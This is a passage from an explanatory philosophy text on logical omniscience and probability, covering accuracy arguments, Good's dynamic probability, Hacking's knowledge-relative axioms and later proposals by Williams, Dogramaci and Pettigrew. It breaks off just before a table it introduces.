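Dogramaci adopts a version of this rule, which covers both simple consequences and recognized ones. The rule explains Kelly's mistake, because she ought to care whether she is in danger and the conclusion is simple. It doesn't require anyone to work through all of logic.

Clutter cannot be the whole explanation, because many people cared a great deal about Fermat's Last Theorem for three centuries. Under Dogramaci's rule, their doubts are excused because the theorem was not a simple consequence of what they knew and nobody recognized it as a consequence at all. Dogramaci does not define "simple", but gives the example of inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A defender of omniscience could also say that anyone who cares about a theorem ought to care about the lines of its proof,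 in which case a chain of easy steps would again lead to the theorem.

The best answer is that nobody knows which lines those are until someone has found the proof. If ten easy steps are available at each stage, there are 10^50 different chains of fifty steps, and most of them are useless, so finding a proof takes much more work than following one.

Even someone who follows a proof can make mistakes. A person who gets each step right 999 times in 1,000, with independent errors, has about a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. They have good reason to be less sure of the last line than of the first, even though each step looked certain when they took it.

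### The accuracy argument

Some defenders of the axioms appeal instead to accuracy. The philosopher James Joyce introduced this argument in 1998, and Pettigrew sets out a general version in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020). A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the sentence is true, or to 0 if the sentence is false. A common measure of the error is the square of this distance.

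A person with a credence of 0.7 in a tautology has an error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 in every possible world, meaning every complete way things could be, because a tautology is true in all of them. A credence of 1 would have no error in any of them, so the person could have been more accurate whatever the world is like.

The argument also covers the other axioms, and it doesn't rely on betting. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails has a total error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, however the coin lands. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a lower total error in both cases, 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.

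The distance is squared because plain distance rewards exaggeration. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Measured by plain distance, they should expect an error of 0.42 if they stay at 0.7 and only 0.3 if they move to 1. With squared distance, they should expect 0.21 from staying and 0.3 from moving. A measure is called strictly proper if a person with any given credence expects less error from keeping it than from changing it. Joel Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that the argument works for every continuous, strictly proper measure that adds up the errors sentence by sentence. For any incoherent credences there are others that are more accurate in every world, and for coherent credences there are none.

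The millionth digit of pi is 1. The table gives the total squared error for three ways of assigning credences to the ten possible digits.

| Credences | Error if the digit is 1 | Error if the digit is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in each digit | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 in a 1, and 0 in the rest | 0 | 2 |
| 1 in a 7, and 0 in the rest | 2 | 0 |

No possible world has a 7 in that place, so only the middle column counts in the accuracy argument. Certainty in a 1 has no error in any possible world, so it is more accurate than the ten credences of 0.1. But a person who hasn't done the calculation can't tell which column applies, so they know that some assignment is perfectly accurate but not which one. If they become certain of a digit chosen at random, they have a nine in ten chance of an error of 2, for an average error of 1.8.

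They also cannot find an assignment that is sure to improve on 0.1 each. For credences x₁ to x₁₀, the error averaged over the ten possible digits is 1 plus the sum of the ten terms xᵢ² − 0.2xᵢ. Each term is smallest when xᵢ is 0.1, which brings the average to 0.90. Any other assignment has a higher average, so its error must exceed 0.90 for at least one digit. The person with 0.6 in both heads and tails can find a better assignment without knowing how the coin will land, whereas the person with ten credences of 0.1 has to know the digit to do so.

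A great deal therefore depends on which worlds count. Pettigrew points out that if only the actual world counted, the same reasoning would make it irrational to have any credence other than 1 in a truth, including the truth about tomorrow's weather. Pettigrew counts only the worlds that the person has not yet ruled out, which may include worlds where the digit is a 7. This builds on Hacking's rule that the axioms bind a person only where they know the logic. (A similar choice arises over whether a sure loss counts against someone who could not see it coming.)

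Dogramaci objects that accuracy and rationality are different. A person who believes Fermat's Last Theorem on a hunch has a perfectly accurate belief, but not a rational one. The accuracy argument identifies the credences that would be best to have, but a defender still has to show that a rational person would have them.

### What an ideal reasoner would be like

Defenders usually reply that the axioms describe ideal rationality. Dogramaci distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". The first is "simplified", as when a physicist ignores friction. Simplifying makes a theory easier to work with, but gives no reason to believe its false results. Smithies agrees, and compares this use to ecological models that allow fractional numbers of animals in a population. The second meaning is "perfect", so an ideally rational person never breaks any rule of rationality. Smithies uses the word in this second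 sense, as does Christensen on Dogramaci's reading.

Dogramaci sees no reason to think that such a person would have unlimited memory or speed. "Calculate faster!" is a rule for becoming an ideal calculator. Somebody could also become the ideal counter of jellybeans in jars, but nobody ought to. Haim Gaifman compares computing power to running speed. A person who cannot run at 40 mph is not irrational, and Gaifman sees no more reason to call someone irrational for lacking the computing power that omniscience would require.

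Smithies argues that a logical truth is itself the source of justification for believing it, so everyone already has conclusive justification for believing every theorem, whether or not they have seen a proof. This answer does not depend on speed. A proof enables people to use the justification they already have. Smithies imagines two people, Good and Bad, who believe the same theorem. Good has proved it and Bad has guessed. Both have justification for the belief, but only Good's belief rests on good reasoning. An ideal reasoner would always use the available justification.

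This explains why logic differs from the weather, since beliefs about the weather are justified by experience. But Dogramaci notes that Smithies moves without argument from having justification to believe something to being required to believe it. People have justification to believe countless dull things about the room they are sitting in, and nobody thinks worse of them for not forming those beliefs. If the same is true of a theorem, people are permitted to believe it but not required to, and the axioms need the requirement.

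Pettigrew reaches a conclusion like Smithies's for a much narrower class of reasoners. I. J. Good proved that a person who uses conditional probabilities to take in new information never expects to make a worse decision by first getting information that takes no effort or resources to obtain. A version of the theorem also holds for accuracy. A creature that could reason instantly and without effort could get all logical information this way, so it would have every reason to become logically omniscient. It would still need time and resources to gather evidence about the world, by travelling or running experiments, so it need not know all the facts. This is a clear reason for treating logic specially, but it depends on reasoning being instant and effortless. Omniscience about arithmetic would also require the creature to do something that no computer program can do.

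### From the ideal to actual people

An ideal that nobody can reach might still help people judge how well they are doing. In 2007 Christensen described a case that tests this. Someone proves a fairly complex theorem of logic, checks the proof several times, and must decide whether to bet their house against a nickel that the proof is correct. If the house is worth $400,000, the bet is favourable only if the chance of a mistake is below about one in eight million. Any sensible person would refuse. Yet the axioms require certainty in the theorem, which would make the bet worth taking.

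Smithies accepts that ideal rationality recommends the bet and that ordinary rationality rejects it. On this view, ordinary standards rank options as the ideal does but exclude those that a person cannot take on the basis of good enough reasoning. Smithies gives the example of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. Shaking the opponent's hand would be best, but the player is so angry that they might hit the opponent with the racquet, so they should walk off the court.

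Smithies shows that the ranking cannot be based on how close credences are to the ideal ones. A list might contain 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that a person can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The reasonable credence is 0.5 in each. Someone who guesses all hundred correctly and is certain of every guess matches the ideal exactly, but has reasoned terribly. Smithies therefore ranks credences by the quality of the reasoning behind them. This seems right, but it gives the probability axioms little role in the ranking, since the lucky guesser satisfies them on this list and the reasonable person does not.

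Christensen came to think that even an ideal reasoner may need to be uncertain about logic. In *Christensen on ideal rationality*, Schwarz discusses a person who correctly works out a complex logical truth and then receives evidence that their reasoning is unreliable. Christensen thinks this person should become less confident in that truth, even if they are ideally rational. Schwarz rejects this for ideally rational people. Smithies holds that such evidence prevents people from using their justification for the logical truth but doesn't take the justification away.

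*Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2022) gives a more general account of how the two standards fit together. A library user ought to return a book by 6 p.m., but if it is 5:40 and they are an hour away, they ought to return it tomorrow and pay the fine. Both instructions rest on the same library rules and differ only in what they treat as fixed. In the same way, people ought never to forget their evidence, but if they have forgotten some, their credences ought to fit what they remember. The norms for limited people follow from the shared ranking once we treat some of their limits as fixed.

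Carr then argues that only the top of the ranking is free of convention, because an ideal theory can allow every valid inference. Below the top, a community has to settle on a small set of rules that its members can use and check, and other sets would have served equally well. One of Carr's examples is an imaginary mathematician who goes directly from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, but most people would call it a lucky guess.

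This is a good reason to study the ideal, but Carr concedes that the ideal rules do not determine how to rank whatever falls short of them, and that getting closer to them is not always an improvement. Carr discusses a related point that the economist Amartya Sen made about theories of justice. We can compare two options without knowing the best one, just as a hiker can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which is the tallest in the world.

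Thorstad (2023), in *Why Bounded Rationality (in Epistemology)?*, answers part of Carr's objection by counting only fixed features of the mind as relevant limits, though what is rational still varies from person to person. *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) argues that anyone who wants robust norms, as Carr does, must check whether results about ideal reasoners also hold for others.

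The accuracy argument shows that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate, but many other coherent credences are far less accurate. Suppose tomorrow is dry. Coherent credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain have a total squared error of 1.62, while incoherent credences of 0.3 and 0.6 have an error of 0.25. A person with limited time may have to choose between making their credences coherent and making them accurate, a conflict that Thorstad has examined in several papers.

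According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to its discussion of Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* (2024), Thorstad wants to judge how people inquire more than the beliefs they end up with. Quick rules of thumb can then be rational, because they save effort that is better used elsewhere. For the digit of pi, this changes the question from whether a probability of 0.1 is coherent to whether the calculation is worth doing. But someone who sensibly decides against the calculation may still have to price the ticket.

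## Good's dynamic probability

I. J. Good called a probability dynamic if it can change through calculation or thought without any new empirical data. For example, Good would have given a digit a one in ten probability of being 7 before calculating the digit, and changed that probability afterward. Good proposed the idea in 1950, returned to it in 1968 under the name "evolving probability", and developed it in a 1977 paper on computer chess and the measurement of knowledge. The philosopher André Kukla also used "Evolving probability" as the title of a 1990 critique. The idea changes the probability axioms in one place, by requiring a person to be certain of a consequence only after seeing that it follows.

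### The revised axiom

Good (1950), in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, starts from what he calls a body of beliefs, which is a set of comparisons such as the judgment that rain tomorrow is more likely than the roof collapsing. A person supplies some comparisons and uses the theory of probability to derive others. The body of beliefs is reasonable if the derivations never lead to a contradiction.

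One of the book's six axioms, A4, gives logically equivalent statements the same probability. Every theorem is equivalent to the basic assumptions of logic and mathematics, so every theorem gets probability 1. A4 therefore rules out a probability of 0.1 for the uncomputed digit of pi, which Good thought natural "at any rate for betting purposes". He suggested keeping the other five axioms and replacing A4 with A4′, which says that if you have seen that two statements are equivalent, they have the same probability. In 1977 he made the same change to a simpler rule, replacing "P(E | H) = 1 when H implies E" with "P(E | H) = 1 when we have seen that H implies E".

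The change affects what it means to be unreasonable. Good describes a beginner who makes three judgments about throwing two dice: the six results of the first throw are equally probable, the 36 results of the pair are equally probable, and a six on the first throw alters the chance of a six on the second. The second judgment gives a double six a probability of 1/36. The first and third give 1/6 multiplied by something other than 1/6, which cannot be 1/36. Under the original axioms, these beliefs were unreasonable from the start. Under A4′, Good says, a body of beliefs that leads to a contradiction should be called "now unreasonable". He expected the change to appeal to intuitionists, a school of mathematicians who identify mathematical truth with proof.

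Probabilities that change in this way need a label for the time, or for the person's body of beliefs at that time. The 1950 book has a symbol for a person's state of mind at the moment of judging, but Good soon drops it. He counts two conflicting comparisons as a contradiction if the person made them within a fairly short period. Under this rule, someone who gives a 7 a probability of 0.1 at ten o'clock and 0 at eleven, after doing the calculation, would have contradicted themselves. Restoring the label makes the two statements compatible, because they are then about probabilities at different times.

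In 1977 Good compared dynamic probabilities to the line "x = x + 3" in a computer program. The line tells the computer to add 3 to the current value of x and store the result as the new value. It is absurd only if read as an equation, since it would then imply that 0 = 3. Good claimed that dynamic probabilities likewise contain no real inconsistency. He is right about values held at different times. But at ten o'clock the definition of pi already implies that the digit is a 1, so his claim also depends on counting an implication only after somebody has seen it.

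### Chess, calculation and knowledge

Chess is a good example of dynamic probability because players have to judge positions whose result under perfect play is already fixed. A player might give White about a 60 percent chance of winning, then revise that figure after working through a few variations, without getting any new empirical data.

Suppose a player can choose between a quiet move, with a 0.5 chance of winning, and a queen sacrifice, with a 0.4 chance. Without further thought the player should choose the quiet move. If a few minutes of analysis would settle whether the sacrifice wins, the player has a 0.4 chance of finding a certain win and a 0.6 chance of going back to the quiet move. The overall chance of winning is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the analysis is worth an extra 0.2. (Good's type 2 rationality, which means maximizing expected utility after allowing for the cost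 of thinking, would also count the time used on the clock.)

Good also points out that people in applied mathematics who need the limit of a convergent sequence often stop when the last three terms are close together and assume that the limit is close too. They have no proof, but they think it very likely and want to save time. The assumption sometimes fails. In the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, the thousandth term adds only a millionth, but the total is still about a thousandth short of the limit. Under the revised axiom, people can give the assumption a high probability below 1.

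Dynamic probabilities also make it possible to measure how much someone learns from a calculation. In information theory, learning that something with probability p is true provides −log₂ p bits of information, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. A coherent reasoner gives every theorem a probability of 1, so a proof provides −log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Someone who gives each possible value of the millionth digit of pi a probability of 0.1 gains −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.3 bits, by computing the digit. The total is the same if they work in stages. A partial calculation that raises the probability of the right digit from 0.1 to 0.2 provides one bit, and finishing the calculation provides the other 2.3.

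The measure depends only on how surprising the result is. A mathematician who is 90 percent sure of a famous conjecture gains about 0.15 bits from its proof, far less than from learning an unimportant digit of pi. As a measure of knowledge, it therefore leaves out the importance of a result and the work of finding it.

Good also applied the idea to a puzzle about scientific theories. Fresnel's laws describe how much light a surface such as glass reflects and lets through. They follow from Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electricity and magnetism. Something that follows from a theory must be at least as probable as the theory, yet Maxwell's equations may seem more probable than Fresnel's laws. Suppose a physics student gives Maxwell's equations a probability of 0.9 and Fresnel's laws 0.7. The standard axioms forbid this. Good's revised axiom permits it until the student sees the derivation,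 and then at least one of the numbers has to change. The student can raise Fresnel's laws to 0.9, lower Maxwell's equations to 0.7, or move both to a figure in between. The axiom does not determine which, and a sensible choice depends on how good the evidence for each was.

Dynamic probability explains a preference for Maxwell's equations only in someone who has not yet seen the derivation. Good observes that a hypothesis that elaborates another, and so implies it, is less probable but may be much more useful and interesting. A physicist who has followed the derivation and still prefers Maxwell's equations may prefer them for those reasons.

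### Today's value and the expected later value

If probabilities may change whenever someone thinks, there has to be some limit on how they change. A natural one is that a person's current probability should equal the average of the values they might hold later, each weighted by how likely they now think it is. Someone who thinks a digit has a 0.1 probability of being 7, and plans to compute it, expects to end at 1 with probability 0.1 and at 0 with probability 0.9. The average is 0.1, which equals their current probability.

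Mersenne's number, 2^67 − 1, is a less trivial example. About one in 46 whole numbers near 2^67 is prime, so a mathematician who knows nothing else about the number might start with a probability of 0.022 that it is prime. The mathematician then plans to look for prime factors below 135. About 11.3 percent of whole numbers have none, and among such numbers near 2^67, about 19.1 percent are prime. The search will therefore change the probability to 0.191 if it finds no factor and to 0 if it finds one. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.113 × 0.191, or about 0.022 again. The mathematician could skip the search, because Pierre de Fermat had shown by 1640 that every prime factor of 2^67 − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 134. Recalling that theorem raises the probability from 0.022 to 0.191, and Lucas's proof then lowers it to 0.

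The requirement rules out plans that treat a failed search as no evidence. Suppose somebody gives a number a 0.5 chance of being prime and an hour's search a 0.3 chance of finding a factor, and plans to lower the probability that the number is prime to 0 if the search succeeds and keep it at 0.5 if the search fails. The expected later value is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is below the present 0.5. An opponent who knows the plan can profit from it. Before the search, the opponent sells the person a 50-cent ticket that pays one dollar if the number is prime and a 15-cent ticket that pays 50 cents if the search finds a factor. Both prices are fair by the person's own probabilities. If the search fails, the opponent buys the first ticket back at the person's new price, still 50 cents.

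| | Search finds a factor | Search finds no factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on "prime", bought for 50 cents | loses 50 cents | sold back, no gain or loss |
| Ticket on "factor found", bought for 15 cents | gains 35 cents | loses 15 cents |
| Both together | loses 15 cents | loses 15 cents |

The loss of 15 cents is the difference between 0.5 and 0.35. To avoid it while keeping the other numbers, the person should plan to move to a probability of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, if no factor turns up. The person can notice and correct this mistake without knowing whether the number is prime, so a limited reasoner can realistically meet the requirement.

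The requirement is also weak. A person who gives a 7 a probability of 0.9 for no reason still satisfies it, because they expect to end at 1 with probability 0.9 and at 0 with probability 0.1. The average uses the person's own probabilities, so the requirement does not correct them if they are unreasonable. It also covers only the outcomes that the person has thought of. A mathematician can list the possible results of a search for factors, but not the ideas that might occur to someone during a year of work on a conjecture.

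### What the axiom leaves open

The revised axiom places no constraint on a probability until somebody has seen a relevant implication. It therefore allows both 0.1 and 0.9 for the uncomputed digit, as Levi's commitments did. Good was content to leave "a little freedom of choice to the individual". He defined numerical probabilities from alternatives that a person judges equally probable, such as the cards in a well-shuffled pack. Somebody who judges the ten digits equally probable will arrive at 0.1, but the axioms do not require that judgment. For a conjecture about infinitely many numbers, there may be no obvious set of equally probable alternatives to start from.

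Good also does not explain what counts as seeing an implication. The people who heard Wiles's first, faulty proof of Fermat's Last Theorem may have thought they saw that the theorem followed from accepted mathematics. If seeing includes such cases, the axiom requires people to be certain because of a faulty proof. If it includes only correct proofs, people cannot always tell whether the axiom applies to them, because a faulty proof can look the same as a correct one. In both cases, a person who has followed a correct proof of a thousand lines must be certain of the last line, even though they know they make mistakes in some proofs of that length. It is also unclear whether a person who has forgotten the proof still counts as having seen the implication, or whether a reliable computer's report is enough.

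A4′ can require equalities that a person hasn't noticed. Suppose a student learns one week that the Axiom of Choice is equivalent to the Well-Ordering Theorem, and another week that the Well-Ordering Theorem is equivalent to Zorn's lemma. A4′ then requires all three to have the same probability, even if the student has never put the two results together. This is easy with three statements, but with thousands, keeping all the probabilities consistent is itself a calculation. A student who gives the Axiom of Choice and Zorn's lemma different probabilities has broken the axiom without knowing it. Good's working assumption was that a body of beliefs is reasonable until it proves to be unreasonable, which excuses the student for the time being.

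The addition rule is the most serious problem, because the derivation of logical omniscience also relies on it. Let X be the axioms of arithmetic, with probability 1, and let T be a theorem that nobody has proved, with probability 0.5, so that not-T also has probability 0.5. X and not-T cannot both be true, so if the addition rule applied to every such pair, "X or not-T" would have a probability of 1.5. The addition rule would therefore still require logical omniscience, even though Good has removed that requirement from the rule about certainty.

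The wording of the 1950 axioms happens to avoid this result. Good lets the probabilities of E and F be added if the probability of "E and F" is 0, and a person who has not seen that X implies T can give "X and not-T" a probability of 0.5. But his proof that the addition rule extends from two alternatives to any number uses A4 twice, so under A4′ it works only for people who have seen the relevant equivalences. Good wrote that he thought the theory could be developed "in much the same way" with the new axiom, but he did not check the theorems. The 1977 rule covers only certainty, and leaves it unclear whether addition also requires someone to have seen that the two statements exclude each other.

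### The Statistician's Stooge

Another of Good's devices, the Statistician's Stooge, allows a person to be uncertain about mathematics without changing any axiom. The Stooge is an imaginary assistant who sees all the information but passes on only what the Statistician has asked for in advance. This breaks the usual rule that people should use all the evidence they have, but the Statistician's probabilities can still be coherent because they depend only on what the Stooge reports.

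Seidenfeld and colleagues apply the device to their statistician, who knows π only to five decimals (3.14159) and wants the sixth. The four-step procedure relies on the fact that a random point in a circle falls inside the inscribed square with probability 2/π. An accurate enough estimate of that probability would therefore reveal the digit.

1. The Stooge takes a circle of radius √2 centred on the point (0, 0). The inscribed square has its corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).
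2. The Stooge draws a point at random from the circle and checks whether both of its coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The check does not require a value for pi.
3. The Stooge reports "yes" or "no". All that the Statistician learns about the region is that someone could construct it with ruler and compass.
4. The Statistician treats the chance of a "yes" as an unknown number θ, begins with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and updates on the reports in the ordinary way.

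In the example, the Stooge draws 10^16 points, and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them fall in the square. The Statistician's probability that θ lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990 is then above 0.999. The Stooge, who knows that θ is 2/π, divides 2 by these bounds and finds that pi lies between 3.141592 and 3.141593. The sixth decimal is therefore 2, with a probability of at least 0.999. At a billion points a second, the sampling would take about 116 days, far longer than the short calculation that gives the digit exactly. But statisticians use the same kind of random sampling, known as the Monte Carlo method, for quantities too hard to calculate directly, and the example gives a coherent account of what they learn from it.

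The account works only as long as the Statistician does not know that the region is the inscribed square. A coherent Statistician who knew this would have to set θ equal to 2/π from the start and could learn nothing from the sample. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the Statistician and the Stooge cannot simply ignore this fact, since the Stooge needs it to decide whether each point counts as a "yes". They also ask how the Statistician is supposed to state exactly what she knows about π, so that the Stooge can choose the right quantity to replace it.

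In the example, the Statistician knows that pi lies between 3.14159 and 3.14160, so 2/π must lie in an interval about two millionths wide. She starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives that interval a probability of about two in a million, although she was certain that 2/π lies in it when she thought about pi. Her opinions about θ are therefore not the opinions she had about 2/π. The sample in the example is large enough to make the difference negligible, but a smaller one would leave her unsure of digits of pi that she already knew. She could tell the Stooge to consider only values inside the interval, but her only reason for doing so is that θ is 2/π, which the Stooge has to keep from her.

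## Hacking's rule that the axioms bind only where the logic is known

Good removed the demand for omniscience from the rule about certainty but left it in the addition rule. Ian Hacking's proposal of 1967 takes it out of both. Hacking was responding to Savage's question about a remote digit of pi, and the idea was to make possibility relative to the person. Something is possible for a person if that person does not know it to be false. As Dogramaci sets out the proposal, credences still cannot be negative, but the other two axioms apply only on a condition:

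1. If a person knows that A is a logical truth, so that denying A is impossible for them, their credence in A should be 1.
2. If a person knows that A and B exclude each other, their credence in "A or B" should be their credence in A plus their credence in B.

The condition on addition covers the case that Good could not handle. The axioms of arithmetic and the denial of an unproved theorem exclude each other, but nobody knows this until someone proves the theorem, so until then nobody has to add their credences in the two.

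The rule also gives a sensible answer for the millionth digit of pi. A person who hasn't done the calculation still knows that the digit has exactly one of ten values. Their ten credences must therefore add up to 1, but they can be 0.1 each. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in each value has made a mistake that they could find without calculating the digit.

Hacking's rule also allows a stranger kind of doubt, in which someone is certain of A and of "A implies B" but unsure of B. Suppose a tourist knows that it is Monday and that the museum is closed if it is Monday, but is walking there anyway because they have not put the two facts together. Their credence is 0.2 that the museum is closed and 0.8 that it is open. Once they notice that "it is Monday" and "the museum is open" exclude each other, the addition rule applies, and their credences in the two can't add up to more than 1. Since their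 credence that it is Monday is already 1, their credence that the museum is open has to fall to 0.

Hacking could have required people to know whatever follows from their knowledge by a simple step like this one. He imposed no such conditions because he thought they "lead disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge", a phrase from his 1967 paper that Skipper and Bjerring quote in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. As a result, Kelly did not break the rule when she failed to conclude that she was in danger, even though she knew that she was near a bear cub and that this was dangerous.

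### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

Pettigrew restates Hacking's idea so that we can calculate which credences a person may have. A world here is any assignment of true or false to the sentences in which the person has credences, including assignments that logic forbids. The person rules out worlds through observation and reasoning. Their credences must then be a weighted average of the truth values in the remaining worlds, counting true as 1 and false as 0, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. De Finetti proved that these are exactly the credences that never lead a person to accept a set of bets that loses money in every remaining world. If the remaining worlds are exactly the ones that logic allows, the rule is equivalent to the ordinary axioms.

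In Pettigrew's example, a person has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but the person does not realize this at first.

| Worlds the person has ruled out | Worlds left | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | Nothing |
| Those where C differs from "A or B" | 4 | C gets at least as much credence as A and as B, and no more than their sum |
| Also the one where A and B are both true | 3 | C gets exactly the sum |

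The ordinary addition rule appears only in the last row, after the person has learned both what C means and that A and B exclude each other. In the first row, the person may have a credence of 0.9 in A and 0.1 in C.

### Doubts about logic itself

Hacking's proposal covers people who do not know what follows from what. In *Rational Illogicality*, Williams considers someone who is unsure which logic is correct. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". A short argument leads from "L or not-L" to the contradiction "L and not-L". One philosopher, Ada, concludes that "L or not-L" is not a logical truth, and rejects it. Another, Beth, keeps it and rejects the principle that L is true exactly when L. A listener who finds both views plausible might have a credence of 0.5 in "L or not-L". Ada thinks the credence should be 0 and Beth thinks it should be 1. If rationality requires everyone to follow the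 correct logic, the listener is irrational whether Ada or Beth is right.

Williams thinks the listener is perfectly reasonable, and proposes a theory called doxastic probabilism ("doxastic" means "about belief"). It replaces the logically possible worlds with the worlds the person thinks possible. As in Pettigrew's version, credences must be a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds. The listener can give half the weight to worlds that fit Ada's view and half to worlds that fit Beth's.

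What a person thinks possible can differ from what they know. The mathematicians who accepted Wiles's first, faulty proof did not know that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, because the proof did not establish it. Hacking's rule therefore did not require them to be certain of the theorem, but Williams's rule required certainty from any of them who could no longer see how it might be false.

Williams also gives an example in which a person is unsure about an inference that almost everyone accepts. Modus ponens is the rule for inferring "C" from "A" and "if A then C". In 1985 the philosopher Vann McGee published some apparent counterexamples to it. One concerned the American presidential election of 1980, when polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It seemed right that a Republican would win, and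 that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. But it seemed wrong to conclude that if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson, because if Reagan lost, the winner would surely be Carter.

Suppose Sally has read this debate and has a credence of 0.8 that modus ponens is valid. She is certain of A and of "if A then C", but has a credence of only 0.5 in C. A rule that covers only the logic she knows does not apply here, because she does not know that modus ponens is valid. Williams's rule requires her credence in C to be at least 0.8, because the worlds where modus ponens holds have a total weight of 0.8 and C is true in all of them. She may divide the other 0.2 as she likes, so her credence in C can be anything from 0.8 to 1. The rule does not settle whether 0.8 was a reasonable credence in modus ponens.

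### Whether the weakened axioms require anything

Dogramaci objects that nobody could ever break Williams's rule. Suppose a philosophy student works through Descartes's argument and becomes certain of being a thinking thing, but remains unsure of existing. This doesn't break the rule if, as far as the student is concerned, a thinking thing might not exist. Or suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 in rain, 0.5 in snow and 0.75 in "rain or snow". If they think that rain and snow exclude each other, their credence in "rain or snow" should be 1. But we can always take them to think that it might both rain and snow, and then 0.75 is fine. Dogramaci argues that we are never correct to call people irrational when we could interpret them in this harmless way.

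Ellery Eells had made a similar complaint about Hacking in 1985. Hacking thought a Dutch book could still show that a bettor was irrational if the bookmaker knew no more than the bettor. According to Skipper and Bjerring, Eells replied that such a bookmaker will not notice an incoherence the bettor has missed, so anyone unaware of being incoherent counts as rational.

Pettigrew replies to Dogramaci that even if there is no sentence that everybody has to be certain of, it does not follow that nobody has to be certain of anything. For example, Pettigrew has taught logic many times and has repeatedly proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", and so has ruled out every world in which this is false. If a mental lapse then left Pettigrew with a credence of 0.5 in it, that credence would be irrational.

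This answer works only if a person's credences do not determine which worlds they have ruled out. If a credence of 0.5 were enough to show that a world was still open, Dogramaci would be right. Pettigrew treats ruling out worlds and setting credences as separate but closely linked mental processes, either of which can go wrong without the other. That is plausible for someone who has written out the proof a hundred times. But people who have never done any logic are allowed almost any credences, as in the first row of the table, though Pettigrew would criticize them if the thinking they avoided was worth the effort.

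In comments on Dogramaci's paper, Williams suggested another way to separate what is possible for a person from their credences. A person might accept a particular logic, whatever their present credences, and only the worlds of that logic would then be possible for them. Someone who accepts classical logic would be mistaken to say that a contradiction might be true. But if they were also confident of the axioms of arithmetic, they would have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem. Williams concedes that this brings back the original problem.

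Skipper and Bjerring show that requiring worlds to respect just the obvious inferences would still leave only the worlds that logic allows. The argument from easy steps applies to worlds too, because a world where a theory's axioms are true and one of its theorems is false must violate some obvious step in the theorem's proof. Gaifman responded to the difficulty by restricting the set of sentences. Other attempts to give Hacking's rule more content have focused on how credences should change when a person reasons.

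### Dogramaci's rules for reasoning

Dogramaci keeps Hacking's link with knowledge but changes it in two ways. First, the requirements depend on what people are in a position to know, since otherwise they could escape a requirement by refusing to believe something. Second, the requirements cover only claims that a person is considering or ought to be considering, as in Harman's exception to the rule against clutter. People are in a position to know what follows by a simple step, but they need a proof to be in a position to know a remote theorem. Kelly is at fault under this revised rule.

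Dogramaci then turns the requirements into instructions for reasoning. They include these three, which apply to someone who is considering the claims in question:

- **Certainty.** If the person is also considering evidence that puts them in a position to know A, they must adopt a credence of 1 in A on the basis of that evidence.
- **Entailment.** If they are in a position to know that "A and not-B" is false, and their credence in B is lower than their credence in A, they must raise the one or lower the other until it no longer is.
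- **Partition.** If they are in a position to know that exactly one of several claims is true, they must revise their credences in those claims so that they add up to 1.

The words "on the basis of" mean that someone who has a proof in front of them, but is certain of the theorem because of a dream, breaks the first rule even though their credence is right. As Dogramaci argues in *Rational Credence Through Reasoning* (2018), credences in logical truths are rational because of the reasoning on which people base them.

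The physics student has a credence of 0.9 in Maxwell's equations and 0.7 in Fresnel's laws. The entailment rule allows this until the student is in a position to know that Maxwell's equations cannot be true while Fresnel's laws are false. After following the derivation, the student must make the credence in Fresnel's laws at least as high as the credence in Maxwell's equations, but is as free to choose how as under Good's revised axiom. The partition rule allows even more choice. A detective who knows that either the butler or the maid committed a murder, but not both, cannot have credences of 0.7 and 0.5. The detective could change them to 0.7 and 0.3, or to 0.01 and 0.99.

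Dogramaci acknowledges that the list lacks rules about when a credence is not justified. Someone who decides on a hunch that the millionth digit of pi is certainly a 7, and gives the other nine values a credence of 0, therefore breaks no rule on the list. The obvious rule to add is that certainty requires knowledge, but it has exceptions. If God picks a real number at random, a person can reasonably have a credence of 1 that it will not be 42, without knowing this.

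The certainty rule may also be too strict. A person who knows a theorem because they have proved it must have a credence of 1 in it, and so should be willing to bet a house against a nickel on it. Dogramaci could reply that anyone with a serious chance of having made a mistake does not know the theorem. But Dogramaci does not define "in a position to know", so it is hard to tell how often this reply would be available.

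### Pettigrew on learning from proofs

Pettigrew's rule for learning is more exact. The ordinary rule of conditional probability requires the person to have had an earlier credence in whatever they learn. This is not always so with logic. The person who discovered that C meant "A or B" had credences only in A, B and C, and none of these states the discovery. Pettigrew's rule, called superconditioning, works with worlds instead:

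1. Find weights for the open worlds that produce the person's present credences.
2. When reasoning rules out some worlds, set their weights to 0.
3. Divide the remaining weights by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and use them to calculate the new credences.

Pettigrew proves that anyone who plans to change their credences in a way that fits no such set of weights is vulnerable to bets, made before and after the discovery, that together lose money in every world they had not ruled out at the start. Some other combination of present credences and plan would also be more accurate in all those worlds.

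Suppose the physics student learns only that if Maxwell's equations are true, so are Fresnel's laws. The student's present credences do not fully determine the weights. The weight on both being true can be anything from 0.6 to 0.7, and the table shows the two extremes.

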